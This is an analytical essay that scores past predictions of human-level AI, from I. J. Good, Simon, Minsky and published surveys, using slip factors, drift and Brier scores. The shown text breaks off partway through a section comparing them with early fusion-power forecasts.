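# Past timelines for AI, fusion and spaceflight, and how to forecast human-level AI while the brain is poorly understood

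## What a predicted date claims and how to score it

Human-level AI is a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when such a machine would arrive, most famously Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Physicists and officials have done the same for fusion power (electricity from joining light atomic nuclei) and for crewed flights to Mars. Many of those dates have passed without the predicted event. Forecasters still give dates for human-level AI, some only a few years away, and anyone planning around such a date needs to know how much the past failures count against it.

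Embarrassing quotations alone aren't enough to judge the old predictions for AI, fusion and spaceflight. We need to score the predictions by one method, allow for those that nobody recorded or remembered, and separate wishful thinking (judging an event nearer because one wants it) from other causes of error. Then we can check whether recent AI forecasts repeat the mistake, and calculate how far to move or widen them. Finally, because neuroscientists can't yet explain how the brain produces intelligence, we need to decide whether the builders of human-level AI need that explanation, and how the lack of it affects a range of dates.

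### Dates, ranges and distributions

A single date is very hard to grade because nobody expects the event in exactly that year, and the forecaster hasn't said how large a miss would surprise them. A range is better if it comes with a probability. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a 70% range of 10 to 120 years, or 2026 to 2136.

A full probability distribution gives a probability for each year and for "never". Survey researchers approximate one by asking for a few points on it. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do most human jobs. Among the most-cited AI scientists who answered, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

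Summarizing such answers as one date requires a choice, such as between the median and the mean. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the 50% year had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean four decades past the median. Disagreement between people also differs from one person's uncertainty. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), the researchers who surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972 seem not to have asked for confidence levels, so their results show how far the respondents disagreed but not how unsure any of them was.

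### Good's guess of 1959

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good is a useful worked example because he put an error range on his first guess and then kept revising it in print. He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". The guess was conditional on somebody building one within the next 100 years, which he called "odds on" (more likely than not). He counted the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason against an early date. His reasons for an early date were that electronic parts might run a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could select designs intelligently where evolution had worked blindly.

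Twenty years divided by 1.5 is 13.3 years, and multiplied by 1.5 it is 30, so his range ran from about 1972 to 1989. By 2026 at least 67 years had passed. The **slip factor** is the actual waiting time divided by the predicted one:

slip factor = 67 / 20 = 3.35

Good would have had to write "multiplied or divided by 3.35" for his range to reach 2026. The figure is only a lower bound for as long as the event hasn't happened. (Someone who counts the language models of the early 2020s as really useful artificial brains can stop the clock there, but still gets a factor slightly above 3.)

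Good didn't say how likely he thought the truth was to fall inside his range. If he meant about two chances in three, each end of the range is one standard deviation from his middle guess on a logarithmic scale. Then 67 years is ln 3.35 / ln 1.5 = 2.98 standard deviations above that guess, and a bell curve gives a wait at least that long a chance of roughly 1 in 700.

Good might have been over-optimistic or overconfident. **Over-optimism** means predicting dates that are too early on average. **Overconfidence** means giving a range that is too narrow, wherever its middle lies. If Good was only over-optimistic, we can keep his factor of 1.5 and move the middle of his range from 20 years to about 45, so that the range just reaches 67 years and runs from 30 to 67. If he was only overconfident, we can keep the middle at 20 years and increase the factor to 3.35, which gives a range of 6 to 67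 years.

Correcting for over-optimism and correcting for overconfidence explain Good's missed prediction equally well, but they change a current forecast in very different ways. If a forecaster says in 2026 that human-level AI is 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, correcting for over-optimism moves the range to 2056–2093, while correcting for overconfidence widens it to 2032–2093. A government planning for the earliest date in the range would have thirty years to prepare under the first correction and six under the second.

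It takes many forecasts to tell over-optimism from overconfidence. One measures over-optimism by averaging the misses, and overconfidence by counting how many of the forecast ranges contained the outcome. If the ranges were given with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts, so nobody can do this count properly for human-level AI. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND Corporation report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) This lack is a large part of the reason for looking at fusion and spaceflight.

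Widening a range makes it safer but less useful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a quotation Muehlhauser found in a 1977 article. That range won't be proved wrong soon, but it is little help to a planner. A fair score has to reward a range for being narrow as well as safe. One way is to compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the year the event occurred.

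Suppose a rival of Good's had said "five to 500 years" in 1959, and thought 5 to 50 years as likely as 50 to 500. Good's forecast gave 1979 a probability of about 4.9% (on the two-in-three reading) and his rival's gave it 1.1%, so Good would have won by more than four to one if the artificial brain had arrived that year. For 2026, Good's probability is 0.017% and his rival's is 0.32%, so the rival would win by about nineteen to one if it arrived then.

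### His later dates, and drift

Good's next date had no error range. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a machine that could learn how it was built and design a better one, after which science would develop explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". He did give a range for the cost, which he put at 500 million dollars, within a factor of ten either way. He also said that his expectations might be wrong.

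Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The standard way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Nobody built the machine in time, so if Good meant 60%, he scores 0.36. He would have scored 0.81 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. A single miss at "more probable than not" is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster.

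In 1970 Good went back to giving a date with a range. Muehlhauser quotes "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004, from *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), though the article's abstract has only "within a few decades".

| Stated in | What Good was predicting | Date | Slip factor by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | a really useful artificial brain | 1979 (1972–1989) | at least 67/20 = 3.35 |
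| 1962 | a machine that designs better machines | 1978 | at least 64/16 = 4.0 |
| 1964 | an ultraintelligent machine | more likely than not by 2000 | at least 62/36 = 1.7 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984–2004) | at least 56/24 = 2.3 |

The last column makes the later forecasts look too good because they have had less time to run late. A forecast that isn't due yet has a lower bound below 1, whether or not it turns out to be accurate.

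**Drift** is the number of years by which a predicted date moves for each calendar year that passes. Good's central dates give:

- 1959 to 1962: (1978 − 1979) / 3 = −0.33
- 1962 to 1970: (1994 − 1978) / 8 = 2.0
- 1959 to 1970: (1994 − 1979) / 11 = 1.4

Drift is the number of years a predicted date moves later per calendar year. A fixed date has a drift of 0. At a drift of 1, the event stays the same distance away, as in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Good's date had a drift of 2 between 1962 and 1970. Muehlhauser judged by eye from a chart of published predictions that the median date for AI forecasters as a group had a drift of about 1, though those forecasters had different machines in mind.

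A steady drift implies a slip factor. If a forecaster starts with a wait of W years and the predicted date moves d years later each year, the remaining wait shrinks by 1 − d years each year. If the event comes when the remaining wait reaches zero, the actual wait is W / (1 − d) years, so the slip factor is 1 / (1 − d). A steady drift of 0.5 doubles the wait, and one of 0.7 slightly more than triples it. At a drift of 1, the remaining wait stays at W years.

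Good's 1970 revision gave a range of 14 to 34 years, or about 22 years multiplied or divided by 1.56. In eleven years he had moved his central date fifteen years later to correct for over-optimism, but he had barely changed the relative width of his range, so he had not corrected for overconfidence.

### Forecasts with conditions

In 1959 Good gave a date range for the machine on the condition that it would be built within 100 years, and that condition is still open. If somebody builds the machine before 2059, the condition is met and his range was wrong. If nobody does, the range isn't scored, and the claim left to grade is that the machine was "odds on" to be built by then, which will have failed.

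The condition also weakens Good's claim about 1989. If "odds on" means 60%, and his range is still read as a two-in-three chance, then the chance of arrival by the upper end of the range is 84% if the condition holds. The overall chance he gave to an artificial brain by 1989 was then 0.6 × 0.84, or about 50%. The 1 in 700 figure applies only if the condition holds. People who quote the range without the "if" make Good sound much surer than he was.

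More often the condition is money or effort. In 1964 Good thought that $100 billion might pay for simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars per neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of it. Nobody has spent that sum on a simulated brain, so the claim is void and counts as neither a hit nor a miss. If a forecaster also gave a probability that the condition would be met, that probability should be scored separately. A forecaster who mentions the missing money only after the date has passed made an unconditional forecast and should be scored on it.

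To get a plain probability out of a conditional forecast, one has to put the pieces back together:

P(by the date) = P(funded) × P(by the date, if funded) + P(not funded) × P(by the date, if not funded)

If a project has an 80% chance of success with funding and a 10% chance without it, and a one-in-four chance of being funded, its overall chance of success is (0.25 × 0.80) + (0.75 × 0.10), or 27.5%. Newspapers may print the 80% without the funding condition, and twenty years later people will remember the forecast as a broken promise.

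Some conditions are too vague to check. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and it isn't obvious whether a pandemic or a long chip shortage would qualify. Precise conditions are still worth setting. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts that depend on particular levels of investment or particular policies, because an official who is told only that there is a 20% chance can't tell whether any of their decisions would change it.

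### Which machine?

A predicted date also depends on what has to exist by then. Muehlhauser's definition is unusually exact. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggests that someone worried about jobs might change these numbers to 70% of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human worker. Changing the cost limit alone could move the date by years, because a machine that costs 10,000 times a worker's pay would replace hardly anyone.

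In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labor.

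Sarma and colleagues explain that gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording doesn't support this, because it covers only whether machines *could* be built, not whether anyone has put them to work. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to be close to beating them at every job. Much of the 69 years therefore looks like an effect of phrasing, since respondents had the same evidence about AI to go on. Sarma and colleagues also report that dates for the same definition shift by 10 to 15 years depending on whether surveyors ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance.

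Good also changed what he was predicting. In 1959 he predicted a machine that would be really useful, but in 1964 and 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine, which had to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is a higher bar than human-level AI. Some of the fifteen-year delay in his predicted date may be extra time he allowed for a harder machine. If so, the drift of 1.4 overstates how much he had changed his mind.

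## Scoring the AI predictions made between 1957 and 2012

### Simon and Minsky

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had delivered the paper as a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957, but both men were responsible for its content. One prediction was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The final slip factor is 40/10 = 4.0.

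Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1967. In the mid-1970s programs still couldn't cope with important theorems, so he was wrong about that too. He predicted that critics would credit computer music with considerable aesthetic value, which is hard to score because he didn't say which critics or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and a judge whom Simon trusted found it aesthetically interesting. (The fourth prediction, about the form that theories in psychology would take, is just as hard to grade.)

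None of these predictions is a forecast of human-level AI. Simon did say that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he said only that this would happen "in a visible future". Muehlhauser thinks Simon sounds as if he expected very general machines within a few decades. That is a fair reading, but it can't be scored because Simon gave no date.

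Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another proved mathematical theorems, and a third played decent checkers. A manufacturer was using a computer to design small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

In 1960 he predicted something much closer to human-level AI. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No machine could do that in 1980 or in 2026, so the slip factor is at least 66/20 = 3.3.

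The sentence comes from a passage about jobs, in which Simon relied on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person but only twice as much digging. If machines are scarce, a firm should use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems.

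Muehlhauser takes this passage as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything. Simon also distinguished between the two claims, saying that machines could "technologically" do any work but that people would "economically" still do some of it. The best support for Muehlhauser's reading is that Simon left problem solving to people, which would be odd if machines could think as well as they can. The passage does show that Simon wasn't predicting that nobody would have a job by 1980, but his prediction about what machines would be able to do still failed.

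Marvin Minsky was vaguer. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Because he said "may", the forecast can't fail, although he died in 2016 without seeing such a machine. In 1967 he went further and wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, the forecast fell due in 1997, when a computer could beat the world's best chess player but couldn't hold a conversation or understand a story. The slip factor by 2026 is at least 59/30, or about 2.

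### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme prediction in the record may not be genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Darrach added that other researchers thought this might be wishful and suggested fifteen years instead.

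Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that report that Minsky denied it at the time. One mentions a long written rebuttal, but nobody seems to have produced a copy. Muehlhauser also found a 1990s interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up".

Darrach made other mistakes that count against him. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, one of the researchers who spent time with him, said that the laboratory was changing computers during that visit and showed him nothing.

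The quotation also fits badly with Minsky's published prediction of "within a generation" in 1967. He would have had to cut that estimate to a fraction of its length by 1970, with no obvious breakthrough in between. Darrach may still have quoted him accurately, because people say rasher things to journalists than they put in books, but the quotation shouldn't be used in any calculation. Including it would make the early researchers look considerably worse, because even its later limit of eight years gives a slip factor of at least 56/8 = 7, about twice Simon's.

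### The cautious voices

Many people who heard the optimists weren't convinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.) John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

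Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the same discussion. A friend who had ranked scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains put him slightly on the side of those who saw a resemblance. But Shannon suspected that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

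In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that didn't expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

John McCarthy was already giving his range of "five to 500 years" at the end of 1972, while seeking continued military funding for his Stanford laboratory. He argued that researchers hadn't yet identified the main problems, so nobody could say how many discoveries were missing. The field might need one stroke of genius and then only a few years' work, or it might need a long series of such breakthroughs. McCarthy may have learned this caution from experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent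 machine in a decade.

Pierce and Shannon were more cautious than Simon and had better judgement, but neither took Simon's risk of giving a date, so we can't calculate a slip factor for a prediction like "a long way in the future".

A survey from 1972 is more useful because its respondents did choose dates. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Michie wrote that the field had no objective basis for such forecasts. As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, he said little about the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the poll.

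Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, took the median answer to be 50 years, which is longer than in almost every survey since. She noticed that the respondents seem to have had only about five options, so people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The slip factor by 2026 is at least 54/50 = 1.08 if the predicted wait was 50 years, and at least 1.54 if it was 35. Both are well below Simon's 3.3, though about as much time has passed since the survey as since his prediction.

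The survey shows that researchers didn't keep predicting "twenty years" indefinitely, but it came fifteen years after Simon's speech, so it can't show that they were cautious in 1957. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

| Stated in | Forecast | Due | Slip factor by 2026 |
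| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 40/10 = 4.0 (final) |
| 1960 | Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | at least 66/20 = 3.3 |
| 1961 | Minsky: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | no date | can't be scored |
| 1967 | Minsky: few kinds of intellectual work beyond machines | about 1997 | at least 59/30 = 2.0 |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life*: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | disputed, so left out |
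| 1972 | Median answer reported by Michie: adult human intelligence | about 2022 | at least 54/50 = 1.08 |

### Why the early dates were too early

According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early AI researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would apply to everything else that requires intelligence. If so, predicting when a computer would become chess champion would be nearly the same as predicting when human-level AI would arrive. But according to the same history, the researchers already had evidence against this belief, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unremarkable and many brilliant people play chess badly.

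It's easier to see what was wrong with the idea by looking at how a chess program chose its moves. Michie describes the standard method, which goes back to Shannon and Turing:

1. The program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth.
2. It gives each position at that depth a rough score, using a formula that a programmer has written.
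3. It works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the move with the highest score and the opponent will always pick the one with the lowest.
4. It plays the move that comes out best.

This method works for games with fixed rules and no hidden information. It doesn't help a program understand a newspaper, because nobody can list the legal moves or write a formula for the score. Programmers could therefore reach the chess milestone without getting much closer to a general machine, and Deep Blue's victory in 1997 didn't produce one.

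Even in chess, the computation this method requires grows quickly. If each player has about 30 legal moves, a computer must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, positions to look two moves ahead for each side, and 30⁸, or about 656 billion, to look four moves ahead for each side. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about one move further ahead for each side. Michie calls this growth the "combinatorial explosion" and the natural enemy of the AI researcher. Programmers found ways to skip lines of play that couldn't matter, which slowed the growth but didn't stop it.

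A program that searches by trial and error can solve a puzzle with few possibilities, but doubling the number of steps can multiply the work by a million. Because of this combinatorial explosion, small demonstrations misleadingly suggested that a somewhat better program or a bigger computer would solve a realistic problem.

The known remedy was to give the program knowledge that ruled out most of the possibilities. One of Michie's examples is Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds. One ether he lists had 11,428,365 possible structures. Chemical rules and a reading from a mass spectrometer left 22,366, and data from a second instrument left one.

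He also describes a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries arrangements will fail on a large enough board. A person can notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. This argument works on a board of any even size, but in 1973 no program could invent that sort of shortcut.

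For most real tasks, people had no short list of facts to give the computer. Michie borrows a pair of sentences in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A translation program needs to know a good deal about politics to tell who "they" are. Formal logic caused trouble even in tiny worlds, such as one imagined by a colleague of Michie's, in which a blind robot hand had to move a red object between two places. A programmer had to state everything that each action left unchanged, and the extra statements made automatic reasoning unworkable. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a computer than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon, because a few equations describe the spacecraft's surroundings, while on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked or the door locked.

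The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the main objection of the time in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report. He argued that early success on easy tasks didn't show that researchers were on a path to intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". Simon's 1957 list of programs is a good example, because he treated a checkers player and a letter reader as the start of steady progress towards the full range of human problems.

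Later writers disagree about Dreyfus, and some say he was badly informed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them until he read Dreyfus's original report, which he found largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote carelessly that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. A learning system on a modern digital computer may therefore disprove his literal claim without refuting his argument about those methods.

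According to the first-step objection, a few early successes reveal little about how much work remains. This is as much a reason to give a wide range of dates as to give a late date, so the objection doesn't supply a better forecast. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including Dreyfus's critique and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field took shape. They similarly concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that all kinds of AI prediction needed more uncertainty.

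Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists at the time if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next, so his guess deserves little weight. Pierce's reply to Minsky is better evidence of what people could have known at the time, because Pierce doubted the optimists without hindsight.

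### The expert-systems boom

The second wave of excitement about AI, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. Companies had begun to buy them. The first commercial success was R1, which configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

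A company can make money from R1 without anybody believing that it will become a general intelligence. If the boom had been about human-level AI, we would expect many forecasts from those years, but researchers who later gathered published forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both based their forecasts on when computers would match the estimated computing power of the brain, which had little to do with expert systems.

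Senior researchers also tried to curb the enthusiasm. Drew McDermott and his colleagues introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, while the boom was still growing, to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Minsky and others complained that expert systems relied on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

Some evidence points the other way. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and journalists sometimes wrote as though a breakthrough were close. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but thinks the excitement was mainly commercial, and the shortage of dated forecasts supports his view. The disappointment that followed is a reason to distrust claims about AI products, but it adds almost nothing to the count of failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

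### The collected predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample, so several researchers have tried to gather every published date. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature, and they found 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

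To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger machine, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Somebody who says "in about 100 years" and somebody who says "within 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule puts them 50 years apart. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited other people to make their own estimates. He also admitted that the collection included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

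Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts being common. The most popular distance was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The two groups looked almost identical. They concluded that experts added nothing to a forecast of AI, and that experts and laypeople were probably guessing in the same way. (They also thought that failed predictions looked like all the others, a comparison that needs a correction for selection.)

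That result about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction, and the label covered both experts relying on their own intuition and laypeople relying on experts. 62 entries had this label and 33 didn't, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. They both agreed that the finding rested on an error.

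So their "non-experts" included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, and their "experts" included Darrach, the journalist from *Life*. I. J. Good, Moravec and three other people were in both groups. This overlap makes the groups look more alike, though Grace says the repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

Armstrong then made a new comparison using four groups that Grace and her colleagues had sorted by field. The AGI researchers are those who worked specifically on general intelligence.

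| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data no longer support the claim that experts and laypeople give the same dates. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, and it may exist because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it.

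Dates about twenty years away are still popular in Armstrong's new comparison, but less so than in the original data. In the original data, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. In the new comparison, the window has to be 50% wider to include the same share. Most forecasters of human-level AI didn't say "about twenty years" in either version.

### Who made the predictions

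AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. Its editors removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added a few predictions that the search had missed, for a total of 65.

In the cleaned data, the year people made a prediction is almost uncorrelated with how far ahead they looked (the correlation is 0.13). People in different years predicted similar waits, which agrees with Muehlhauser's estimate of a drift of about 1. This isn't a strong test, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

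In all six forecasts from before 1980, the predicted wait was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. This supports the view that the pioneers were unusually optimistic, but six predictions is a very small sample, and some of the forecasters knew one another's work, so their predictions may not have been independent.

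Surveys also tended to give later dates than public statements by similar people. The median date was 2051 for AI researchers who made public statements and 2062 for those the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The editors estimated the difference at around a decade across seven comparisons, but in three of them the survey result fell within the range of the public statements, and in one the survey result was two years earlier.

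Muehlhauser then looked at where the 65 predictions had come from. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by futurists who had discussed the future of technology together on a few mailing lists since the 1990s, and 23 came from Kruel's interviews. These three groups supplied 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser also lists 29 "other" predictions, which would bring the total to 75. Nineteen would make the numbers add up.)

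The people who collected the predictions had close links with many of the people who made them. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was among the futurists on the mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts among machine-learning researchers would have found rather different forecasts. The 65 predictions are therefore not independent, and their spread of dates may be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

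The collection is even less useful for measuring how late human-level AI is relative to forecasts. Many of its forecasts were made after 2000 for dates that are still in the future, so they have no informative slip factor yet. From before 1971, it has five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists. The survey Michie reported has more than sixty answers from only slightly later, and a typical answer was much less wrong than Simon's forecast.

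## Scoring the fusion predictions

Fusion is a better test of long-range forecasting than human-level AI. Physicists agree on the goal and can measure their progress toward it, and we know how a few of their predictions for specific dates turned out.

### What has to happen before fusion reaches the grid

The easiest fusion fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of about 100 million degrees. The fuel must also be dense enough for collisions to be common, and it must keep its heat long enough. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. It cools if it touches a wall, so most experiments hold it in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, usually inside a machine called a tokamak. The main alternative is to crush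 a pellet of fuel with lasers so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

Multiplying the temperature, the density and the confinement time (a measure of how well the plasma keeps its heat) gives the "triple product". As the anonymous plasma physicist behind Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) explains, this number determines the gain, or Q:

Q = energy released by fusion / energy delivered to the fuel

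Q leaves out the electricity the machine needs for its magnets or lasers, and the losses in turning heat into electricity. A forecast of "breakeven" can therefore mean very different things.

| Milestone | What it requires | Reached by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific breakeven | Q = 1 | With lasers, in December 2022; never in a magnetic machine |
| Electrical breakeven | The output could generate as much electricity as the machine uses | No |
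| Demonstration plant | A plant sends electricity to the grid | No |
| Commercial plant | A plant sells electricity at a competitive price | No |

The first two milestones are much further apart than they sound. In late 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced an average of 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. That was a third of the heat that its operators injected into the plasma. John Holdren, a physicist and former science adviser to President Obama, works out the electrical balance in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). Neutrons carry 80% of the fusion energy, and a power station could turn at most half of that into electricity. Helium nuclei carry the other 20%, which a plant might convert at 90% efficiency:

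11.6 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 6.7 megawatts

JET used about 500 megawatts of electricity, so it fell short by a factor of about 70, yet a journalist could truthfully have written that it was a third of the way to breakeven.

### Dates given between 1955 and 1980

The best-known early forecast came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955. He predicted that scientists would find a method for controlled release of fusion energy within two decades, which didn't necessarily mean a working power station by 1975. If the laser result of 2022 counts as such a method, the final slip factor is 67/20 = 3.35. If the method has to be good enough for a power station, the factor is at least 71/20 = 3.55. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years is late by about the same factor.

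The speed of fission's development may explain why twenty years seemed reasonable. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that physicists explained uranium fission in about 1939 and Enrico Fermi's team had a controlled chain reaction by 1942. Early fusion researchers also had almost no data on how quickly a plasma loses heat. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (Shubov, 2021) reports that a 1946 British patent described a reactor with a radius of 1.3 metres and assumed a confinement time of 65 seconds, which was at least 100,000 times too long.

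In 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had achieved fusion. Its director, Sir John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain, but the team later withdrew the claim, as Fumento (2017) recounts in *State of the Union*. Cockcroft's stated confidence gives a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better). There is no slip factor because he was judging an experiment that had already taken place.

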